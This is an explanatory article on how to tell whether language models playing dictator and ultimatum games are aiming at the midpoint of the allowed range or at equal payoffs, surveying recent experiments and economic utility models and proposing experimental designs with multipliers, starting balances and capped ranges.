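# Do language models choose the middle of the range or the equal payoff? Experiments that separate the two

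## Why does an even split not show what a language model is aiming at?

Economists study fairness and generosity with small games about dividing money. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum with a second player, who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would keep all of it, but people usually give some away. They give about 28 percent on average, according to the meta-study that *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) uses as its human benchmark.

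In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive amount, so in theory the proposer offers as little as possible. In practice, people offer around 40 percent, and responders often reject offers below 20 percent, as Polachek, Romano and Tonguc recount in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026). Proposers may therefore offer more partly to avoid a refusal. The recipient in the dictator game can't refuse, so a dictator's gift is a cleaner measure of what the giver cares about.

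Since 2023, researchers have also had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play these games. The model reads the rules as text and replies with an amount. Many models often reply with half. Several different rules for picking a number lead to half in the standard game, so that answer alone doesn't show that a model is aiming for fairness.

### Two points on the same number

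A typical prompt is short. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioral-science tasks for AI models, gives the model 100 dollars to divide and asks for one specific amount for the other player. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires the reply to be a single integer between 0 and the endowment, the sum the dictator starts with.

The allowed range is the set of numbers the decision maker may choose from. With a 100-dollar pot, it runs from 0 to 100. The interval midpoint is the number halfway between the lowest and highest allowed choices, here (0 + 100) / 2 = 50. You can calculate it without knowing who gets what, because it is 50 on any scale from 0 to 100.

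The equal-payoff point is the choice that leaves both players with the same final amount. If the dictator gives x dollars, the dictator ends with 100 − x and the recipient with x. The two amounts are equal when x = 50.

In the standard game, the middle of the range is also the equal payoff, because the range runs from zero to the whole endowment, the recipient starts with nothing, and each dollar given arrives as one dollar. A model that tends to pick the middle of any scale therefore gives half, and so does a model with inequality aversion, a preference for smaller differences between the players' final payoffs.

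Altruism, or valuing the other player's payoff for its own sake, can also lead to a gift of 50. Suppose a giver values the recipient's money exactly as much as its own, and each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The giver might, for example, choose the gift x that maximizes √(100 − x) + √x. This sum is 10 when the giver keeps everything, about 14.07 at a gift of 40, and highest, about 14.14, at a gift of 50. The formula therefore leads to an even split without rewarding equality as such.

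### The first reading: fairness

In *Playing games with GPT*, an early experiment on a language model, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) took an even split as a sign of fairness. They had GPT-3.5 play the dictator game, compared its choices with those of people in laboratory experiments, and reported that it tended towards fairness even more strongly than the people did. They ran the simulations between June 9 and June 20, 2023, on the version of gpt-3.5-turbo then available, which OpenAI has since superseded.

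A standard dictator game could not justify the label "fairness", because choosing the midpoint of the range would have produced the same gifts. Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, later repeated the experiment with a multiplier on the gift. They reinterpreted GPT-3.5's gift of half as a focal point, a choice that stands out for a reason other than its payoffs.

### Newer models do not all give half

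Polachek and colleagues tested ten models in both games in 2025 and early 2026. They adapted the instructions from a 2011 field experiment in Northeast India, varied the pot from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and sent each model 300 requests per pot in each game. In the prompt, they told the model to respond as if human and pointed out that the lowest possible gift would earn the proposer the most money, so any model that gave half did so despite a fairly plain hint to give less.

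Average share given to the recipient in the dictator game, in percent, from the experiment by Polachek and colleagues:

| Model | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49.0 | 48.3 | 49.7 | 47.6 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 48.2 | 46.1 | 42.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.7 | 38.5 | 12.7 | 26.7 | 46.8 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25.4 | 47.0 | 30.9 | 44.8 | 24.8 |
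| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.4 | 22.7 | 24.8 | 13.1 | 16.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3 | 20.7 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.5 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(Two labels are uncertain. The paper's own list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 where the results have GPT-5.1, and Claude Opus 4.5 where they have Opus 4.1.)

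Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o stay near half at every pot. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 replies at three of the pots and exactly a fifth in all 300 at another. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original 2023 fairness result, never averaged above 21 percent here. This shows that giving half was not a fixed trait of GPT-3.5, but it does not refute the 2023 result, because the wording and the model version both differed.

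The dictator and ultimatum games allow the same range of offers, and the same offer would equalize payoffs in both, provided the responder accepts it in the ultimatum game. GPT-4 gave about half as dictator but offered only 17 to 32 percent in the ultimatum game, so neither "always take the midpoint" nor "always equalize" describes its behavior across both games. A proposer seeking money would do the reverse and offer more when the responder can refuse. Polachek and colleagues interpret GPT-4's lower ultimatum offers as a failure to grasp the threat of refusal.

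Evidence on later models is thinner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of a 100-token pot, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. The paper does not report results for each model in the dictator game, and the most capable models had only one trial per condition.

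### Offers above half

Some models go past both points. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, ran the ultimatum game with six models and pots from 10 to 10,000 dollars. They also varied whether the model played for itself or advised a human, and whether the responder was a human or another AI. The average offers were:

- GPT-5 mini: 7.5 percent
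- Gemma 3 27B: 23 percent
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: 33 percent
- Llama 3.3 70B: 44 percent
- Mistral 7B: 62 percent
- Llama 3.2 3B: 68 percent

An offer of $68 out of $100 is $18 above the midpoint of the range and gives the responder $36 more than the proposer keeps. A proposer who dislikes inequality would not offer that much, because every dollar beyond $50 widens the gap. Nor would a self-interested proposer, unless it feared that the responder would refuse an even split.

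The models' written explanations mostly express that fear. In one, Mistral 7B recommended keeping 1 dollar out of 10 and handing over 9 to make acceptance as likely as possible. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training for helpfulness and politeness leads to such offers, though their experiment does not test this. They also warn that a model's stated reason does not prove how it arrived at its number.

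Fear of refusal cannot fully explain the models' offers, since some models also give away most of the pot in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. Einwiller and colleagues found that an even split was the central tendency for most of the eight models they tested. When models departed from it, they tended to give more, and Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away the larger part. These gifts could reflect altruism, a habit of deferring to the other party, or confusion about the task.

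An average near half can also hide very different offers. Llama 3.3 70B offered 44 percent on average, but in Araujo and Uhlig's regression it offered roughly 92 percent of a 10-dollar pot when it played for itself against another AI, and about 20 percent when it advised a human. An average near 50 percent is evidence that a model is aiming at the middle of the range or the equal payoff only if its individual replies are near 50 percent too.

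### What else "half" could mean

A model might also split evenly for reasons other than aiming at the midpoint or an equal payoff. It might follow a rule of giving away half of what it holds, which depends only on the endowment and not on the limits of the range or the recipient's final amount. Or it might answer 50 just because the number is round and familiar.

The answer options can also make an equal split hard to interpret. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) describes a dictator game with three options: a split that clearly favors the receiver, an equal split, and one that clearly favors the proposer. The equal split is also the moderate option between two extremes, so a model that avoids extremes would pick it whatever the payoffs were.

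A model that splits evenly may also be aiming at equal counts. Giving each player the same number of units gives them the same benefit when the units are dollars, but not when a unit is worth more to one player than to the other. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had AI agents negotiate over shared resources for projects with different needs. Both agents requested identical quantities in 12.5 percent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended in a worse joint result than the agents could have reached. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made identical requests most often (15.9 percent) and GPT-5 Mini least often (10.7 percent). All three models tested did this in only a minority of rounds, but the results show that equal numbers can occur even when they help neither side.

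Finally, a model may offer half because it remembers that answer from its training. These games are staples of economics courses, and models have learned from the literature on them. Polachek and colleagues print reasoning in which DeepSeek-R1 recalls that human proposers tend to offer 30 to 40 percent, or sometimes 40 to 50, before settling on about 5 rupees out of 20. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) records replies about a different game, matching pennies, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash names the 2001 paper by the economists Goeree and Holt.

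It is hard to say how much such recall drives the choices. Araujo and Uhlig considered a "Parrot Mode", in which models copy results from the experimental literature, and concluded from the models' written explanations that it plays little or no role. Their warning about stated reasons applies here too, because a model can reproduce a textbook answer without citing the textbook. However, the human results that DeepSeek-R1 recalled were mostly below half, so memory of the experiments would not by itself produce an exact 50.

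### What a bigger pot can rule out

The easiest variation is to change the amount of money. It does separate some of these explanations, as the predicted gifts show:

| Rule | Pot of 100 | Pot of 200 | Pot of 300 | Pot of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Interval midpoint | 50 | 100 | 150 | 37.50 |
| Equal-payoff point | 50 | 100 | 150 | 37.50 |
| Half the endowment | 50 | 100 | 150 | 37.50 |

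A tendency to pick the number 50 doesn't explain the even splits well. In the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, half the pot was 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 rupees, never 50, and GPT-4 still gave about half each time. Those halves are all round numbers, so a general tendency to pick round numbers could still explain the result. The experiment by Einwiller and colleagues makes that unlikely for at least some models. Its amounts included sums with 10 and 20 decimal places, and its units ranged from several currencies to liters of water and kilograms of rice. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku barely moved from an even split throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash varied much more, giving away a larger share when the sums were larger and a far larger share when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin".

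Changing the pot size can also show that a model does not consistently follow either the midpoint or the equal payoff. When Sonnet 4.5 gave 400 rupees out of 2,000, it was 600 short of both. But when a model gives half, changing the pot size cannot show why, because the two points are the same for any pot. If the pot is E, the midpoint of the range from 0 to E is E/2, and a gift of x leaves the players equal when E − x = x, which also gives E/2. This is true even for an odd sum. With 101 dollars and whole-dollar gifts, both points are at 50.50, and gifts of 50 and 51 are equally close to it. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change something other than the pot size, such as how much the recipient gets for each dollar given.

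## How can an experiment pull the midpoint and the equal-payoff point apart?

An experimenter can change three things in the dictator game: what a gift is worth to the recipient, how much the recipient already has, and which gifts the rules allow. Each change moves either the midpoint or the equal-payoff point and leaves the other in place.

Take a pot of 100 dollars and a gift of x. The dictator ends with 100 − x. If the recipient starts with R dollars and gets m dollars for each dollar given, the recipient ends with R + mx. The two players are equal when 100 − x = R + mx, so the equal-payoff point is

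x = (100 − R) / (1 + m).

This formula does not include the limits of the allowed range, which alone determine the interval midpoint. If gifts can run from a to b, the midpoint is (a + b) / 2. In the standard game, R is 0, m is 1 and the range is 0 to 100, so both formulas give 50.

### Three ways to move a point

The number m is the transfer multiplier. With m = 2, the equal-payoff point is 33.3, because the dictator keeps 66.7 and the recipient gets twice 33.3, which is also 66.7. With m = 0.5, the recipient gets half of what the dictator gives, so the dictator has to give 66.7 to leave both players with 33.3. The midpoint is 50 in both cases.

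Economists used multipliers in experiments on people long before anyone tried them on language models. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students divide tokens. In a typical question, a student had 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points if passed on, a multiplier of 2. The multiplier ranged from a quarter to 4 across the experiment. Dodivers and Rafai also varied the multiplier when they tested GPT-3.5.

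Giving the recipient an amount R at the start also moves the equal-payoff point, which becomes (100 − R) / 2 when m = 1. A recipient who starts with 40 therefore needs a gift of 30 for both to end with 70. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2012), in *Are dictators averse to inequality?*, ran this design with people. As they raised the recipient's endowment from zero to match the dictator's, the average gift fell from 30 percent of the dictator's endowment to less than 12 percent, and the share of dictators who gave anything fell from 75 to 26 percent. A habit of choosing the midpoint cannot explain the drop, because it would have kept gifts constant. Inequality aversion can explain it, but so can altruism, if a dollar helps someone less when they already have plenty.

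The two changes together can push the equal-payoff point to the edge of the range. In *Direct Tests of Individual Preferences for Efficiency and Equity* (Cox and Sadiraj, 2010), both players started with $10 and the experimenters tripled every gift. Payoffs were equal at a gift of zero, while the midpoint was $5. Nineteen of the 30 dictators gave something, and the average gift of $3.60 put the recipient $14.40 ahead. Those 19 were not trying to equalize payoffs. The other 11 are harder to classify, because a selfish dictator would also have given nothing.

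Changing the allowed range moves only the midpoint. If the rules cap gifts at 80 dollars, the midpoint drops to 40 and the equal-payoff point stays at 50. If they instead set a floor of 20 dollars, the midpoint rises to 60. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) extended the range below zero by letting dictators take money from the other player.

### What five rules predict

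The table compares five simple rules. Unless a column lists a different value, the recipient starts with nothing, m is 1 and gifts can range from 0 to 100.

| Rule | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | R = 40 | Range 0 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interval midpoint | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Equal payoff | 66.7 | 50 | 33.3 | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| Total-maximizing | 0 | any | 100 | 100 | any | any |
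| Constant share, equal weights | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

A total-maximizing dictator wants the largest possible sum of the two payoffs. The sum of the payoffs is 100 + R + (m − 1)x, so this dictator gives everything when m is above 1, gives nothing when m is below 1, and has no preference among gifts when m is 1.

Several of these rules describe real people well. Andreoni and Miller found that 40 of their 176 students behaved perfectly selfishly, 25 always gave both players exactly equal payoffs, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever got more points for them. The other 100 fell in between.

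### When does an inequality-averse dictator give?

Someone who dislikes inequality will not necessarily pay to remove it. The standard model comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. For a player who ends with s dollars while the other player ends with o, utility is

U = s − α · max(o − s, 0) − β · max(s − o, 0).

The weight α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β, often called the guilt weight, measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α. They exclude a β of 1 because such a player would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead.

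While the dictator is ahead, one more dollar given costs the dictator 1 dollar and narrows the gap by 1 + m dollars, because the dictator loses 1 and the recipient gains m. The dictator's utility therefore changes by β(1 + m) − 1, which is positive only if

β > 1 / (1 + m).

Beyond the equal-payoff point, each extra dollar given lowers the dictator's payoff and puts the dictator further behind the recipient, so utility falls. The dictator therefore gives the equal-payoff amount if β is above the threshold and nothing if β is below it.

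The threshold is two-thirds at m = 0.5, one-half at m = 1 and one-third at m = 2. Suppose a dictator has β = 0.4. Keeping all 100 dollars yields a utility of 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 60. At m = 1 an equal split yields 50, so the dictator keeps everything. At m = 2 a gift of 33.3 leaves both players with 66.7, which beats 60, so the dictator gives. A gift of zero at one multiplier is therefore compatible with inequality aversion, even if the same dictator equalizes payoffs at another.

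Average gifts can mislead for the same reason. Suppose half of all dictators have β = 0.4 and half have β = 0.6. Their average gift is 0 at m = 0.5, 25 at m = 1 and 33.3 at m = 2. The average rises with the multiplier although the equal-payoff point falls, because a higher multiplier lets dictators equalize payoffs by giving up less, so more of them do it. A gift above the equal-payoff point is much stronger evidence against the model, since no permitted values of α and β produce one.

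In the standard game, the model predicts that people give either nothing or half, except exactly at the threshold, where it also allows amounts in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data refute this. In one experiment they cite, about 20 percent of people gave nothing, 20 percent gave half and 60 percent gave an amount in between. They propose making the loss from inequality grow more than proportionally with the payoff gap. If the loss is one-hundredth of the squared gap, for example, the best gift at m = 1 is 37.50. With this change, inequality aversion is compatible with any gift from zero up to the equal-payoff point, so an experimenter who sees a gift of 20 at m = 2 cannot rule it out.

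### Why a flat half does not prove a midpoint habit

A model that gives 50 at every multiplier may be ignoring the payoffs and choosing the middle of the range, but some givers who care about both payoffs would also give 50 every time.

If the recipient starts with nothing, a dictator who wants to maximize the product of the two payoffs will give 50 dollars, whatever the multiplier m is. A gift of x makes the product (100 − x) × mx, and changing m scales this product without moving its maximum from x = 50. At m = 2, a gift of 50 leaves the dictator with 50 dollars and the recipient with 100, a product of 5,000. The equal-payoff gift of 33.3 gives a product of about 4,444.

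Economists call these Cobb–Douglas preferences. The general form is s^a × o^(1 − a), where a is the weight on the dictator's own payoff, and the dictator gives a share of 1 − a at every multiplier. A dictator with a = 0.7 always gives 30, and one with equal weights always gives 50. A higher multiplier makes each dollar given do more good, but it also means the recipient needs fewer dollars to be well off, and these two effects cancel out.

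Cobb–Douglas is one point on a scale of preferences with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

U = [a · s^ρ + (1 − a) · o^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ sets how readily the dictator trades one player's payoff for the other's. With equal weights and a recipient who starts with nothing, the best gift is

x = 100 · m^k / (1 + m^k), where k = ρ / (1 − ρ).

At m = 2 this formula gives:

| ρ | Gift at m = 2 | What the dictator is doing |
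|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | close to 100 | maximizing the total |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | leaning towards the total |
| close to 0 | 50 | giving a constant share (Cobb–Douglas) |
| −1 | 41.4 | leaning towards equality |
| very negative | 33.3 | equalizing payoffs |

The altruist of the previous section, who maximized the sum of two square roots, has ρ = 0.5. This giver splits evenly in the standard game but gives more as the multiplier rises, while an equalizer gives less. A multiplier therefore separates these two well. It can't separate the Cobb–Douglas giver from a midpoint habit. (The sign of ρ differs between papers. Inukai, Shimodaira and Shiozawa (2022), in *Revisiting CES utility functions for distributional preferences*, put a minus sign in front of it, so equalizing corresponds to a very large positive ρ in their notation.)

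Preferences would produce an exact 50 at every multiplier only if ρ were almost exactly 0 and the two weights were almost exactly equal. A midpoint habit needs no such coincidence, so it is the more natural first guess. Still, some people do fit the Cobb–Douglas pattern. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, had 76 students make 50 decisions each with varying prices of giving. They estimated preferences for 45 of the students, and five of those had a ρ near 0. One of the five, subject 40, had a ρ of −0.01 and a weight of 0.51, and so gave away about half of the budget at any price.

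Even subject 40's choices are ambiguous. The students chose by moving a pointer on a graph, where a sloping line marked the most they could divide at each price of giving. Spending half of the budget on each player lands exactly halfway along the line, so subject 40 may have valued both payoffs equally or may just have aimed for the middle. Across all students, choices did cluster at half of the budget, but the cluster disappeared when giving was cheap, so a pull towards the middle can't explain most of the choices.

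A test of rationality can't detect a midpoint habit either. Andreoni and Miller checked whether each student's choices could all have come from one stable preference. A student fails if, for example, one choice implies preferring A to B and another implies the reverse. Only 18 of the 176 students had any such violation, compared with 78 percent of simulated students choosing at random in the eight-question version. But someone who always passes half of the tokens makes the same choices as an equal-weight Cobb–Douglas giver, and so has no violations. A language model that always chose the midpoint would also look fully rational.

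### Changing the multiplier and the recipient's holdings together

Giving the recipient money R at the start distinguishes a Cobb–Douglas giver from one who habitually picks the midpoint, because only the Cobb–Douglas giver takes that money into account. With equal weights, that giver's best gift becomes 50 − R / (2m), where m is the multiplier on the gift.

However, when only the recipient's holdings change, altruism and inequality aversion predict the same gift. At m = 1 the formula becomes (100 − R) / 2, which is the equal-payoff point. Any giver who values the two payoffs alike, and values each extra dollar a little less than the last, will equalize payoffs when the total is fixed. The result of Korenok and colleagues is therefore evidence against a midpoint habit, but it does not distinguish inequality aversion from altruism.

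Changing both at once separates all five rules. Let the multiplier be 2 and let the recipient start with 40 dollars:

| Rule | Gift | Dictator ends with | Recipient ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Equal payoff | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Cobb–Douglas, equal weights | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Interval midpoint | 50 | 50 | 140 |
| Total-maximizing | 100 | 0 | 240 |

The equal-payoff gift is (100 − 40) / 3 = 20. The Cobb–Douglas giver maximizes (100 − x)(40 + 2x), which reaches its maximum of 7,200 at a gift of 40. The product is 7,000 at a gift of 50 and 6,400 at a gift of 20.

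A single answer of 50 in this game would not show that the model chose the midpoint, because a Cobb–Douglas giver with a weight of about 0.42 on its own payoff would also give 50. That giver would give about 58 when the recipient starts with nothing, so an experimenter can identify it by asking both questions. Show-up fees can create the same ambiguity. Cox and Sadiraj paid each participant 5 dollars for coming, and if dictators counted that money, an equal-weight Cobb–Douglas giver would have sent exactly 5 dollars, the midpoint.

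A habit of giving away half of the endowment also leads to a gift of 50 in the combined game, and only a change in the range can separate it from a midpoint habit. If the rules cap the gift at 60 dollars, the predictions are 0 for selfishness, 20 for equal payoffs, 30 for the midpoint, 40 for Cobb–Douglas, 50 for half of the endowment and 60 for maximizing the total. A cap of 80 would be a poor choice because it would move the midpoint to 40, which is also the Cobb–Douglas prediction.

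### Cutting the range as a test of consistency

Cutting the range also tests a much broader class of explanations than the multiplier test does, because it checks whether any fixed ranking of outcomes could explain the choices. The multiplier test compares only particular formulas, and someone can always propose a new one.

The argument rests on a principle from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone who chooses an option from a large set should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. For example, a diner who picks fish from a menu of fish, beef and pasta should still pick fish when the kitchen runs out of pasta. *Moral Costs and Rational Choice* (Cox, List and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to dictator games.

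Suppose a model gives 50 when the range is 0 to 100, and the experimenter then caps the gift at 80. The model can still give 50, with the same payoffs as before. If 50 was the best of the original 101 options, it is still the best of the remaining 81, whether the model cares about equality, altruism, its own money or anything else about the payoffs. A model that moves to 40, the new midpoint, is not choosing on the basis of payoffs alone.

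A shortened range has to include the model's original choice. If the cap is 40, a model that gave 50 has to change its answer, so the change proves nothing by itself. The new amount is still informative, because a giver whose satisfaction rises steadily up to 50 would give 40, while one with a midpoint habit would give 20. If the experiment extends the range instead, a model may switch to one of the new options without any inconsistency, but it should not switch from one old option to another.

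Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so an experimenter has to apply the principle to the whole distribution of replies. If no reply was above 80, a cap of 80 should leave the distribution unchanged. If some replies were above 80, they must shift to 80 or below, and the share of replies at each remaining amount can rise but should not fall.

People fail this kind of test too. In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) review experiments in which people became less generous once they could take money or leave the game, and conclude that preferences over payoffs alone cannot explain this. An inconsistent choice therefore does not prove that a model has a habit of choosing the midpoint.

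Cox and colleagues offer a rival explanation called moral reference points, in which people judge a gift partly by the worst and best that the rules allow. In a 10-dollar split, leaving the other player 4 dollars seems generous if the minimum is 0, but it is the most selfish choice available if the minimum is 4. Raising the minimum should therefore lead to larger gifts and lowering the maximum to smaller ones, or at least neither change should have the opposite effect. A habit of choosing the midpoint would also move gifts in these directions.

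A midpoint habit predicts the size of the effect, while moral reference points predict only its direction. The midpoint moves by exactly half of the cut, so a model with a midpoint habit should give $10 less for every $20 off the cap. In the human experiment by Cox and colleagues, removing the more generous half of the options moved the midpoint by $4 in the dictator's favor. The dictators reacted to the range, but far less than a midpoint habit would require. Their average payoff rose by only $1.90, $0.70 and $0.50 in the three versions of the game, and part of that rise may come from people who wanted to give more than the new limit allowed.

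As a control, an experiment can cut both ends of the range equally. A range of 20 to 80 has the same midpoint as the full range, 50. If a model's answers still shift, something other than the midpoint is responsible, such as a reaction to the numbers at the limits.

### How to read the answers

With enough variation in the questions, an experimenter can estimate how closely the gifts follow each point:

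gift = c + b₁ × midpoint + b₂ × equal-payoff point + error.

A model that always chooses the midpoint has b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, and a model that always equalizes payoffs has b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1. A model that always gives half of its endowment has c = 50 and zero for both coefficients. A negative b₂ suggests a form of altruism in which the model gives more when gifts do more good.

The estimate works only if the two points vary independently. If only the pot size changes, the points move together and the regression cannot separate their effects. If only the multiplier changes, the midpoint stays at 50 and its effect cannot be distinguished from the constant c. A better design crosses three ranges with three multipliers. Caps of 60, 80 and 100 put the midpoint at 30, 40 and 50, and multipliers of 1, 3 and 4 put the equal-payoff point at 50, 25 and 20. Across the nine combinations, the two points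 are uncorrelated and the equal-payoff point is always within the range. These multipliers also give whole-number equal-payoff points. A multiplier of 2 would put the point at 33.3, which a model that favors round numbers would never choose, even if it otherwise chose equal payoffs.

Coefficients summarize averages, and very different replies can have the same average. A total-maximizer averages 50 across multipliers of 0.5 and 2 by giving nothing at 0.5 and everything at 2. If b₁ and b₂ are both 0.5, the model may be compromising between the two points, or it may choose the midpoint in half of its replies and equal payoffs in the other half. A study should report the distribution of replies to each question, because only the distribution can show which of these happened.

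In human data, averages can misrepresent what individuals do. Capraro and colleagues describe giving in the dictator game as having two peaks, one at zero and one at half, so the average is an amount that relatively few people give. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, students passed an average of 20 percent of the tokens when the multiplier was a third and 32 percent when it was 3, which looks like mild altruism. But the 25 students who always equalized payoffs passed fewer tokens at the higher multiplier. Andreoni and Miller concluded that researchers have to study fairness person by person. The equivalent for language models is to analyze each model, version and prompt separately before pooling the results.

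A model that gives the maximum might have given more if the rules had allowed it, but an ordinary regression treats the maximum as the exact amount the model wanted to give. Andreoni and Miller instead used a two-limit tobit regression, which treats answers at either limit as possibly cut off. Total-maximizers can also be mistaken for models that aim for the midpoint. They give the maximum when m is above 1, and if the range starts at zero, the maximum is twice the midpoint, so their gifts rise and fall with the midpoint.

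Researchers can fit a CES formula instead of a regression, but Inukai and colleagues point out that in the usual version, the weight on one's own payoff has less effect as choices approach equal payoffs. Small differences in behavior can then lead to large differences in the estimated weight, so it is a poor measure of selfishness for a model that nearly always equalizes payoffs.

Finally, a model may miss the equal-payoff point because it gets the arithmetic wrong. In the standard game, equalizing payoffs only requires halving the pot, but with a multiplier and a starting balance, it requires solving a simple equation. An experimenter can check for this error by asking the model, in a separate prompt, which gift would leave both players with the same amount. If the model answers 20 to that question but gives 50 in the game, a miscalculation probably doesn't explain the gift.

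## What do models give when each unit given is multiplied or shrunk?

Three studies have had language models play a dictator game in which each unit given is multiplied by m before it reaches the recipient. They tested six models, all since replaced by newer ones: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. With a pot of 100 and a recipient who starts with nothing, the midpoint is 50 at every m, while the equal-payoff point is 100 / (1 + m), which falls as m rises. A model that equalizes payoffs should therefore give less when each unit is worth more to the recipient, but GPT-4o, which has the clearest results, gave more as m rose.

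### GPT-3.5: a focal point or a constant share?

Dodivers and Rafai added a multiplier to the 2023 experiment by Brookins and DeBacker and compared inequality aversion, altruism and a focal point as explanations for the models' gifts. They concluded that a focal point explained GPT-3.5's gifts, and that altruism explained GPT-4o's choices better than inequality aversion did.

The GPT-3.5 result is stronger evidence against fairness than for a focal point, because the three explanations leave out constant-share giving. A giver with Cobb–Douglas preferences who weighs both payoffs equally would also give half at every multiplier.

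GPT-3.5 was less generous in the later experiment by Polachek and colleagues, where it gave far less than half. This is one reason to prefer the focal point as an explanation. A settled preference for giving half should have changed less with the new wording, while the pull of a salient number could easily depend on how the question is worded. But this evidence is weak, because the model version changed too.

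"Focal point" could also refer to the middle of the range, half of the endowment or the familiar number 50. Any of these could explain GPT-3.5's choices, and changing the multiplier doesn't show which one does.

### GPT-4o gave more when gifts were worth more

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) gives the fullest set of numbers, though it mainly tested whether people can foresee what an AI would choose for them. In January 2025 the researchers recruited 300 US residents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The participants made economic choices for real money and then predicted an AI's choices in the same problems. Three of the problems were dictator games with 100 tokens, which differed only in whether the recipient got one token, two tokens or half a token for each token given.

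Four models were given nearly the same text as the people. Each model was also told that it was deciding for a busy user, who might receive tokens depending on the answer, and that a token was worth a tenth of a cent. The models were therefore giving away a user's money, and never more than 10 cents of it in these three games. They had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out any reasoning.

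For the two OpenAI models, He and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely ways to begin the reply, used them to calculate a weighted average, and repeated this 100 times. The researchers could not get these probabilities from the Gemini models, so they asked them each question 1,000 times and averaged the replies.

Average number of tokens given out of 100, next to the two points:

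| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interval midpoint* | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| *Equal-payoff point* | 66.7 | 50 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6 | 48.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 31.4 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.6 | 0 | 86.8 |
| People, January 2025 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| People, September 2025 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 20.7 |

GPT-4o split the pot almost evenly at a multiplier of 1, where the midpoint and the equal-payoff point are the same. At a multiplier of 2, it gave 64.0 tokens, 14 above the midpoint and nearly twice the equal-payoff amount, so the user kept 36 and the recipient got 128. At a multiplier of 0.5, it gave 38.6 tokens, so the user kept 61.4 and the recipient got 19.3. Across the three games, GPT-4o gave about 0.76 fewer tokens for each one-token increase in the equal-payoff point.

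These averages fit neither a pure habit of choosing the midpoint nor a pure aim of equal payoffs. By itself, the average of 38.6 at a multiplier of 0.5 does not rule out inequality aversion, because an inequality-averse model could give 66.7 in 58 percent of its replies and nothing in the rest. The average of 64.0 at a multiplier of 2 is much harder to explain that way, because in the Fehr–Schmidt model of inequality aversion, nobody gives more than the equal-payoff amount, here 33.3. To average 64.0, GPT-4o must have given more than that in at least 46 percent of its replies, weighted by probability.

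A model might also change its answer whenever the question changes, regardless of what the change means. He and colleagues didn't test for this directly, but they also asked about pots of 200 and 300 tokens with a multiplier of 1. GPT-4o gave 47.9 and 47.5 percent of those pots, compared with 48.9 percent of the pot of 100. Its share moved by less than 2 percentage points when the pot tripled and by 25 points when the multiplier went from 0.5 to 2, so it was probably responding to the multiplier itself.

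These results also show that the standard game can be misleading. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, found that most of the models it tested favored equal splits in dictator-style games. It described this as consistent with inequality aversion, which it estimated to be stronger than is usual in people. GPT-4o's split at a multiplier of 1 could be described the same way, yet the model moved away from equality as soon as the multiplier changed.

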